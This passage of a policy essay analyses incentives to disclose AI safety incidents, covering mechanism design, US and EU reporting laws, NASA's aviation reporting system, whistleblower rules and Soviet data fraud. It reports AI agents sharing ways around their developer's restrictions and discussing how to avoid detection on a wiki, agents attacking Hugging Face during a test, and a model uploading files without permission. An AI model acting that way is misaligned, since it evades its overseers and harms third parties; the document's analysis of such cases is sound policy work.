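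|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $40 million | $100 million | No |
| Fine of $200 million | $40 million | $50 million | No |
| Fine of $280 million | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Fine of $200 million, but the developer can sell to a few approved customers during repairs and earn $30 million more | $70 million | $50 million | Yes |

The last rule makes honesty pay with a smaller fine, because the developer loses less by telling the truth.

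The official could instead offer a reward for admitting a failure, but would need to know exactly what a delay costs, which only the developer knows. A reward below $60 million would be too small to make honesty pay. If the official could not check the results, one above $60 million would lead developers whose models had passed to claim that they had failed. A fine requires less knowledge because it can safely be too high, provided that audits are accurate and the developer can afford to pay.

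The *revelation principle* shows that no institution, whether a market, a regulator or an international project, can avoid these constraints. Under any set of rules, self-interested people will choose what to do, including whether to lie. A trustworthy mediator could instead ask everyone for the truth in confidence and give them the same outcome that those choices, including any lies, would have produced, so nobody would gain by lying to the mediator. Without a fine, for example, the mediator would let every developer release its model immediately, whatever it reported, so developers would tell the truth but nobody would be safer. As *Mechanism design theory* explains, economists therefore only need to study rules under which honesty is each person's best choice.

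Even the best rules may leave some losses. Myerson describes a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks for both values and sets a price halfway between them if the buyer's is higher. A seller with a value of $0 expects to make $30 by being honest:

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30

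If the seller claims that his value is $80, he sells only to the buyer who values the object at $100, at a price of $90, and expects to make $45, so he will lie. The best plan that treats both sides alike and gives them an incentive to be honest has to block some sales that would have benefited both people. The chance that the mediator will block such a sale is one in twelve.

This plan also depends on confidentiality. If the seller found out that the buyer valued the object at $100, he could expect to get about $67 by lying but only $50 by telling the truth. Similarly, a developer that would admit a danger in private might change its answer if it first learned what its rivals had reported.

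In mechanism design, then, information that people would be worse off for revealing is as unavailable as information that nobody has, unless someone changes the rules. Incentives also affect what people discover. In a footnote, Kirzner cites Hayek's later view that people find out what they know, or could learn, only when they face a problem where it would help them. This bears on an objection an Austrian economist could make, that mechanism design models usually start with people who already know their own circumstances and can describe them. Hurwicz, in a comment printed with Kirzner's paper, suggested that failing to appreciate incentives may be a more serious mistake than overlooking the knowledge problem.

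### Institutions for people who are ignorant and selfish

Another approach is to require institutions to cope with both problems. Leeson and Subrick (2006), in *Robust political economy*, call an arrangement robust if it still improves social welfare when people's motives and information fall short of the ideal. Similarly, *The contribution of market process theory* uses the term for institutions that still work well when people have limited knowledge and do not always put the common good first.

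The political economist Mark Pennington defends markets by arguing, in a 2015 article from the Centre for Independent Studies, that full information is not a valid standard for judging them, since no real institution has it. He also points out that people can protect themselves from a selfish business by leaving it. Knowledge Problem's *Book Review* describes his book as favouring private property, a market economy and limited government.

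Concealed dangers are a difficult case for Pennington's defence of markets. Decentralized discovery works well despite ignorance, and in Hayek's tin market it works despite selfishness too, because a selfish buyer's purchases raise the price and alert everyone else. But a selfish developer with a worrying test result can keep selling its model at the same price. Customers can leave the developer only if they know something is wrong, and Hugging Face could not have prevented the July attack by switching to another developer.

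In *Robust Political Economy Revisited* (2016), a reply to his critics, Pennington insists on judging a proposed institution by the same standard as the one it would replace. An argument for or against decentralized discovery therefore has to compare real AI companies with real regulators. It can't assume a regulator that is well informed and has no interests of its own, or a market in which every warning reaches the people who need it.

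*Robust Against Whom?* (2018) argues that the usual version of this standard may not protect against particularly bad conduct. In the developer example, a large enough fine would persuade a selfish company to report honestly, but a company willing to destroy its test records might escape the audit.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Risk information can be missing for at least four reasons, and better incentives help with some more than others.

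| Why the information is missing | Example | Would better incentives alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows it | How ten years of chatbot use will affect lonely people | Sometimes, if anyone can find out in time |
| Someone knows it but can't put it into words | An experienced tester's sense that a model is being evasive | Rarely |
| Someone knows it and withholds it | A failed test in a company's files | Usually |
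| Someone chose not to find out | The result of an affordable test that a company avoided | Often, but only after someone runs the test |

When nobody knows something, a prize or the prospect of profit can encourage people to try to find out. But no reward can produce ten years of evidence about a product that is one year old, and people may not think of the right question.

A company can also hold evidence without anyone in it knowing. Anthropic's January record, which nobody had read, is like the telephone number on the list beside Kirzner's telephone. Kirzner, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, describes each firm as an island of central planning in a sea of competition, so a large firm has an internal knowledge problem. For example, one of OpenAI's teams saw the agents' messages in May, but the company's leaders did not know about them in July. A bonus for reporting strange behaviour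 might have helped, but only if the team had recognized that the behaviour was important and known whom to tell.

Paying an experienced AI tester more will not help her describe a skill that she can't put into words. A company can hire her, and colleagues can learn by watching her, but this takes time and reaches few people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much more of this knowledge transferable. They cite systems that learn the methods of skilled workers from transcripts and eye-tracking. They also argue that Walmart's analysis of sales data can now give a distant headquarters the kind of knowledge that only a local shopkeeper once had. If the same works for AI testing, a tester's instincts could be recorded for other developers to use. But she might refuse to be recorded if her skill is what makes her hard to replace, in which case the technology would have turned a knowledge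 problem into an incentive problem.

Withheld evidence is the clearest incentive problem. Someone has already found the information and usually written it down, so they could share it as soon as they had a reason to. Sharing it may not be enough, because the recipient also has to understand it. For example, a hospital may need an engineer's help to tell whether a log describes a serious fault.

Knowledge and incentive problems are hardest to tell apart when a company chooses not to learn about a risk. Suppose a developer skips an affordable test because a bad result would force it to make expensive repairs, as in the earlier testing example. A bad incentive has then produced real ignorance. There is no result for an employee to leak or for a court to order the company to produce, and the company's engineers can't repair a fault they don't know about. If an accident follows, the executives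 can truthfully say that nobody knew about the fault.

Correcting the incentive later may not recover what the test would have shown. By then, the developer might have withdrawn the model or deleted the records an investigator would need. Even if the test is still possible, it can't undo harm the model has already caused.

By the Austrian test, a developer's failure to check for a danger can be either a knowledge problem or an incentive problem. A developer with perfect motives would have run the obvious tests and known their results. But no developer can run every possible test, and choosing among them means guessing where an undiscovered danger might be. A skipped test is an incentive problem only if the developer had good reason to run it. Investigators could ask how much the test cost, whether competitors ran it, and whether anyone inside the company proposed it. If the reported resistance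 to a wider search at OpenAI occurred, it would be better evidence of strategic ignorance than the absence of a test nobody had thought of.

Economists also distinguish the incentive to hide a result from the incentive to avoid looking for one. A developer that hides a result creates a problem of *adverse selection*, the difficulty of getting people to share private information honestly. Secretly skimping on testing is a problem of *moral hazard*, the difficulty of getting people to act well when others can't watch them.

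Fixing either the knowledge problem or the incentive problem can bring back the other. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, considers a manager who knows whether a project is likely to succeed. If the state owns the project and pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie about its chances. But if success also depends on his effort, the state must pay him more when the project succeeds. The chance of that reward can tempt someone who can't do the job well to pretend he can.

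AI testers could face a similar conflict. A tester on a fixed salary gains nothing by hiding a bad result, but also has little financial reason to search hard for one. Paying her for each danger she found would make her search harder, but would also give her a reason to exaggerate. Professional pride might keep her careful and honest under either arrangement, but an institution that depended on it would be fragile.

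### What an authority can and cannot demand

These cases give critics of decentralized discovery a strong argument. Unlike the knowledge of Hayek's man on the spot, the result of a failed safety test is usually in a document on a company's server. An authority with the legal power to demand such documents could read them the same day, and it would need to ask only a handful of frontier developers. The knowledge problem is therefore not an objection to an authority that collects this kind of evidence.

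However, the authority must know what to ask for. Casar's question to OpenAI about unauthorized internet access, for example, may not have covered the wiki. Asking whether agents had posted anything on outside websites would have covered it, but someone who hadn't heard of the wiki would have had little reason to ask that. Kirzner's planners have the same difficulty.

If the authority instead demanded everything, it would have the evidence only in the sense that Kirzner's caller has the telephone number. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts left millions to review even after an automatic first stage. AI can help with the search, but someone still has to decide what it should look for.

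An authority can reduce the problem by asking a broader question. For example, it could ask for every case in which an agent acted outside its instructions, without listing the ways this might happen. The developer would then have to judge which cases qualified, and it might interpret the question narrowly to protect itself. A broad question therefore requires the authority to know less but relies more on the developer's incentives.

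Other people can also tell an authority what to ask about. An employee may know which experiment went wrong, and a rival developer may recognize the signs of a fault it has seen in its own models. An official could have used the names and phrases researchers found on the wiki to ask OpenAI for particular records. An authority that listens to many outsiders will probably ask better questions than one that relies only on its own staff, so even compulsory disclosure benefits from decentralized discovery.

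Demanding documents does not help when a company has avoided creating them. The authority would have to order or commission a test, and it would need to know which test to run. Officials and independent scientists can often name useful tests for a familiar danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They may know even less about a new danger than the developer, which sees how its models behave every day.

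Decentralists can reply that all this calls for better rules, not a planner. Hurwicz made a similar distinction in his comment on Kirzner. He described government action that sets the "rules of the game", such as creating property rights through patents, as intervention but not central planning. He would have reserved "central planning" for a government that decides the outputs, inputs or prices of particular goods. By this definition, requiring developers to report dangerous incidents is not central planning, because developers remain free to decide what to build and their customers how to respond.

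Lavoie might object that even limited intervention has consequences no official can foresee. The earlier models partly support him, because rewarding warnings can encourage rivals to speed up, and a duty to disclose can discourage testing. But Econlib also quotes him saying that the profit motive guides an economy under "some agreed-upon rules of social cooperation", and a reporting rule could be one of them. His defence of prices is also weaker for concealed dangers, because the price of an AI model need not reflect the harm it might do to strangers.

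The argument gives less support to a designed endgame, in which an authority chooses in advance how the whole transition should end. That choice would require knowing which research will succeed, how people will use the next model, and what dangers nobody has yet noticed. An authority that can demand failed test results from companies still can't get this knowledge from them, because they don't have it either.

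A better disclosure rule would still have to give people a reason to be honest. Patents do this by giving inventors a temporary exclusive right in return for publishing how their inventions work. A developer that publishes evidence of a danger usually has nothing comparable to sell, so it needs another reason to report, such as legal protection for disclosing or a penalty for staying silent.

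## Reporting laws, protected reports and whistleblower rules

Penalties for silence and protection for disclosure change different parts of a developer's decision. Suppose a developer finds that its agents have misused other people's websites, and that lawsuits and lost customers will cost it $20 million if the public finds out. If there is a 25% chance that outsiders will discover the misuse on their own, silence has an expected cost of $5 million, while publishing a report costs $20 million.

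A fine of F for failing to report raises the expected cost of silence to

0.25 × ($20 million + F)

This exceeds $20 million only if the fine is more than $60 million. Other remedies can work with a much smaller fine. One is a *safe harbour*, a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the person or firm that made it. The table compares the options using invented figures.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the developer report? |
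|---|---|---|---|
| Public report, no fine | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| Public report, $1 million fine | $20 million | $5.25 million | No |
| Public report, $100 million fine | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Confidential report, $1 million fine | $5.1 million | $5.25 million | Yes |
| Public report, $1 million fine, and protected employees who raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $20 million | $10.5 million | No |
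| The same, with a safe harbour that cuts the cost of a public report to $8 million | $8 million | $10.5 million | Yes |

The confidential report costs $100,000 to prepare. Outsiders may discover the episode whether or not the developer reports it, so the $5 million risk is the same either way. A small fine is then barely enough to make reporting the better choice. If officials responded by demanding changes that cost more than $150,000, the developer would again prefer to say nothing.

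### The law in December 2026

US federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). State, European and securities rules cover parts of the gap.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation |
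| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
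| US rule on cybersecurity incidents | Companies with publicly traded securities | An incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Varies |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
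- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It is also the closest match for the German wiki, where OpenAI's agents shared ways around the company's restrictions and discussed how to avoid detection. But OpenAI would have had to report the episode only if it showed a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that even the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas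 Project, told Fortune (2026) that no US transparency law so far would cover these events. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026).

A wider definition would not have helped the wiki's host, because the law does not require a developer to tell the owner of an affected website. If OpenAI knew about the agents by June 22 and the law had covered them, the state would have received a report by July 7, but that report would have been exempt from public records requests. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and other government bodies, though even those copies may omit what a company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025).

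The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Europe's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents to California, but the penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

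New York's law will give developers less time to report incidents than California's, but it may not cover many more events. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same basic facts about each incident. The 72-hour limit comes from the governor's announcement, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* summarizes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the new office has broad authority to write rules, so the office may be able to clarify what developers must report without another law.

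The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines that run from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

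Benton, in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, treats misalignment as something the Act already obliges companies to report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, thinks the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's main categories. Constantin's reading seems closer to the text, because thousands of messages on a dormant website did no obvious serious harm. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report anyway, perhaps out of caution. The European rules therefore came closest of those in force to covering the incident, and they are the only ones under which officials are known to have received a report.

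### Securities rules and federal bills

The SEC's rule would not have covered the wiki even if OpenAI's shares had been publicly traded, because it concerns incidents that endanger a company's own information systems and the agents wrote on other people's websites. A company can also decide that an incident is not material to investors, in which case the four-day deadline does not apply. The US attorney general can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

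Listed developers such as Alphabet and Meta have a broader duty not to mislead investors. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and the company kept quiet until a newspaper reported the flaw that October. Meanwhile, it told investors in its quarterly filings that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over those filings, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

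That sum is far larger than any fine under SB 53, but it was for a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for a pure omission. A listed AI developer therefore takes a serious legal risk if it describes a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened, but a smaller risk if it never mentions the subject. The duty not to mislead also protects investors, so it has little force when the victims are not investors and the share price would not move.

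Several bills before Congress would go further. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill comes closest to covering the wiki because companies would have to report such behaviour even if it had caused no harm. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions.

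In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that the summer's failures showed the need for the mandatory independent audits in his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The version he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

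### Voluntary schemes

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, covers cases whether or not they cause harm or meet a billion-dollar threshold. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which OpenAI expects to be mostly complex cases involving third parties, take longer. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks a case should be disclosed, the employee can appeal to senior leadership.

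The wiki and the attack on Hugging Face both involved third parties, so they would probably have gone on the slow track. The framework therefore makes its firmest commitments about incidents that stay inside OpenAI. This is useful because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about those incidents, but people whose websites the agents have used get no fixed date for disclosure. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and it can delay details for legal or security reasons.

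These targets do not shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the first six cases to October 2025, and OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case, in which a model uploaded files to a public website without asking the user.

No regulator enforces the framework directly. But Merken and Scarcella point out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems, so a company that secretly broke such a promise would take some legal risk.

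The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a scheme for sharing information between developers. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement that now covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information members share: flaws such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to design tests or improve monitoring.

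The forum's agreement is decentralized discovery among six companies. The forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much members share or hold back. The forum is still exploring how to include governments. Limits on how members use shared information also don't solve the problem in Ding's model, because a company that promises not to copy a dangerous capability still learns from the warning that a rival is ahead.

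The forum wants mandatory reporting to remain narrow, with near misses and early warnings shared voluntarily. Its members would benefit from that arrangement, but the argument has some merit. If sharing a finding with other developers automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less. A very broad duty could also make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. However, the wiki was the kind of early warning that the forum would leave to voluntary sharing, and the public learned of it from outsiders.

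### How pilots report their mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes and promising them limited immunity. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

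A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts first check whether the report describes an accident or a crime, because the system does not protect reports of either. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to the reporter and remove identifying details from the account, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote it. The account can then go into a public database, and if it reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

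Reporters get two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The agency can still learn about a violation in another way, for example from radar, and put it on the pilot's record. But under a policy that the FAA sets out in an advisory circular, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

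- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip provides the proof. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace and fears that radar detected it therefore has a strong reason to write to NASA. These exclusions also preserve some deterrence, since a pilot can't deliberately break a rule and then escape the penalty by reporting it.

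NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. They are good evidence of how mistakes happen, because people describe what they saw, misunderstood and tried, but poor evidence of how often, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify most accounts. Suppose there are 4,000 altitude errors one year and pilots report 10% of them, while the next year there are 3,000 and pilots report 20%. Reports rise from 400 to 600 even though there were fewer errors. If the reports are accurate and describe separate events, the count shows only the minimum number of errors.

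The same caution applies to the first summary of critical safety incidents from California's Office of Emergency Services, which must produce one each year from January 2027. If the summary lists few critical safety incidents from 2026, one reason will be that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify as one.

### Why AI companies are harder to protect

Removing names works in aviation because many crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so the details of an incident can point to one of them. If NASA's analysts received a report about agents that overloaded an internal server and then attacked another company, deleting "OpenAI" would not hide much. The analysts could instead publish only the lesson, such as a warning to check whether agents can leave messages on shared servers. Other developers could act on that warning without knowing who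 sent the report, but they would not see details that might help them recognize a less obvious version of the problem.

AI companies would also gain less from immunity than pilots do. Pilots value the FAA's waiver because they know that radar and controllers may catch them. In the earlier example, a developer that stays silent has a 25% chance of a $1 million fine, so a promise to waive the fine is worth $250,000. The developer's main fear is the $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The FAA's waiver does not bind private plaintiffs, so a similar waiver for AI would leave most of that cost in place.

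Legislators could make a safe harbour more valuable by barring plaintiffs from using the report. If this protection covered only the report, plaintiffs could still demand the original logs, as they can when a document is legally privileged. Extending it to the logs could deprive people who were harmed of the evidence they need.

Immunity from penalties can also make developers careless. Suppose a $5 million precaution would prevent an incident that otherwise has a 25% chance of happening and would bring a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $7.5 million, so the developer pays for the precaution. If it can escape the fine by reporting the incident afterwards, it saves $5 million by skipping the precaution. A safe harbour that excluded hazards the developer knew about would restore the incentive to take precautions, but it would also give the developer a reason not to learn about hazards.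 Waiving only the penalty for late reporting avoids this dilemma, because the developer would still face the fine for the underlying carelessness.

Two features of NASA's system would be easier to copy. First, one body collects reports and another imposes penalties. California sends incident reports to its emergency office and leaves penalties to the attorney general, but the office can share the reports with other agencies, so companies can't count on this separation. Second, individuals file the reports. An AI engineer who notices a model behaving strangely may have little to lose if the company's reputation suffers, as long as the company can't identify her, but anonymity is hard to protect when only a few people saw the log.

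In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose dividing information between audiences to deal with rivalry. Details of training and upcoming models would go only to governments. Evidence about risks, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only to developers that contributed some themselves. This gives companies a reason to join. Aviation did not need that incentive, because NASA's database is open to everyone. A company could still contribute trivial findings and withhold the most serious ones. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model safer can be commercially valuable.

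Publishing incident details can help attackers as well as competitors. SB 53's confidentiality rules protect against this, but they also cover old incidents whose details no longer help anyone do harm.

### Protection for employees

Whistleblower rules raise the chance that a concealed incident will be disclosed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

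The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the legislature's analysis confirms that they removed contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who comes across a dangerous result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law, but many worrying results don't violate any law.

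Whether a report is protected also depends on who receives it. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list journalists, other developers or independent evaluators. An employee who warned an evaluator such as METR about an incident could not count on this law for protection. European rules are broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports.

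Some laws also entitle whistleblowers to payment. The SEC awards them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than the $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Larger rewards would attract more reports, but they could also tempt employees to wait until a fault became serious enough to qualify.

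Companies may respond to stronger protection by showing sensitive results to fewer people. That would reduce the risk of a report to the authorities but also make it harder for the company's own engineers to learn from one another. In October 2026, OpenAI's framework let any employee flag a case, which covers more people than SB 53's definition does. However, an employer's policy is easier to change than a law.

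### Required tests

Reporting duties and whistleblower rules only work if someone has the evidence. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer with poor monitoring can report later and may never have to report at all. Strategic ignorance, in which developers deliberately avoid finding evidence, calls for a different rule that requires them to look for it.

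SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it contains. This gives them an incentive to promise little, because they can violate only the commitments they make. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quotes Johnston describing the law's standard as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The group argued that if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

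The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks. It also lets the AI Office run its own evaluations. Benton reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wants the office to use this power instead of relying on companies' reports, and that his colleague Michael McNamara warns that the office needs more staff and resources.

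Regulators would still have to decide which tests to require. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that SB 53 and the AI Act leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, and that experts disagree about which methods are best. Nuclear engineers can list many of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but a general-purpose AI model can fail in ways nobody has listed. A fixed set of compulsory tests would therefore catch familiar dangers but might lead developers to neglect others. Tests can also cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, so a rule that requires more evaluations of dangerous capabilities should also require secure places to run them.

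### General rules or the beginning of planning

A decentralist could reasonably be suspicious of these laws. The government has to decide which events count as dangerous, and California's definition did not cover the year's best-known incident. The usual response to such a gap is to widen the definition. At a hearing in October 2026, California lawmakers called for a "comprehensive" set of AI safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports SB 53 and describes it as a first step. Reporting rules could grow in this way into a requirement to get permission, which a company with hundreds of lawyers would handle more easily than a new competitor.

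Hayek's own writing supports the opposite view. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework, and he counted "the prevention of fraud and deception (including exploitation of ignorance)" among its most essential requirements. He also thought rules on the use of poisonous substances were compatible with competition. A law that makes developers reveal dangerous incidents fits this framework fairly well, because it applies to every developer above a threshold and leaves each free to choose what to build. Singer and colleagues similarly describe SB 53's purpose as generating evidence for later decisions while leaving companies to design their own safety practices.

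The two views differ less about reporting than about what officials may do with the reports. Blumenthal's bill would keep a model off the market until its developer had taken part in a government programme, which would give officials some control over which experiments go ahead. SB 53 gives them no such control, but from a decentralist's point of view it informs too few people. NASA publishes pilots' accounts so that any airline can learn from them, whereas California will send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. A hospital or a rival developer could not use that summary to check its own systems for a reported fault.

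## Whether central control would conceal less

Reporting rules give officials information about risks, but officials can also conceal it. If a single state-run or international project would hide as much as competing companies do, concealment is no reason to prefer central control. A fair comparison depends on what people who find a danger would lose by reporting it under each arrangement, and who could expose them if they stayed silent.

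### What a single project would change

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. It would race to develop AI as capable as people. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in June that no start-up could protect such systems from foreign spies, so the government would have to take charge. Other proposals would give the work to one international body, partly to end the race.

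Ding's model of warnings and pursuit gives a rough idea of how much ending commercial rivalry would help. When the total return from warning is 4, about 21% of laboratories with evidence of danger warn. Without a competitor, a third would, because a laboratory would then warn whenever preparing the warning cost it less than 4. If there were no outside reward, removing the competitor would raise the share only from about 4% to about 6%. In both cases, most laboratories stay silent even without a rival because a warning costs them more than it returns.

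| Influence on disclosure | Competing developers | Single project |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of helping a rival | Strong in a close race | Gone for a worldwide project, but not for a national one |
| Fear of losing customers or investors | Strong | Mostly gone |
| Fear of lawsuits | Strong | Weaker where the state has legal immunity, but courts then uncover less |
| Careers and prestige | Staff and executives | Staff, plus the officials and politicians who backed the project |
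| Means of enforcing silence | Contracts and trade secrets | Classification, with criminal penalties for leaks |
| Outsiders who could expose a danger | Rivals, users and researchers with access to similar models | Few, since nobody else has a comparable model |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, argued in April 2025 that training human-level AI in secret would be unsafe because only a small group of insiders could work on keeping it under control. His argument applies to a state project as much as to a company. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that a US Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage. If they are right, a national project would have a more dangerous rival than any company has, and officials would have a stronger reason to classify its failures.

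### Riazan's missing meat

The Soviet economy had no competing firms, and its planners could demand any figure they wanted. In January 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party leader of Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, promised 150,000 tons of meat that year, three times the quota. In December the national newspapers celebrated his success. The region had actually produced about 60,000 tons, according to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), which reconstructs the fraud from party archives.

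| What Riazan counted towards its target | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat the region produced | about 60,000 |
| Meat that officials bought on other markets, often outside the region | 39,500 |
| Cattle that farms counted at once but kept for fattening, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Meat that farms bought back and delivered again, often only on paper | at least 16,800 |

An inspector from the state statistics office found irregularities in one district, and Larionov had the inspector fired. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the procurement office in another district, wrote to Moscow that the accounts were complete but the meat was missing. The district's party leader called a meeting where 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin's character. The leader then collected more than 60 signatures denying the claims, and Evtiukhin backed down. A senior official in Moscow, Averkii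 Aristov, later described a similar letter from a third district and asked, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?"

Investigators exposed the fraud that autumn, but Moscow then hid part of it. Aristov told regional party leaders that Riazan had met two of its three quotas, about 102,000 tons, although a member of the top leadership had acknowledged a week earlier that the true figure was 60,000. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited Riazan and praised the campaign, so the full truth would have embarrassed him.

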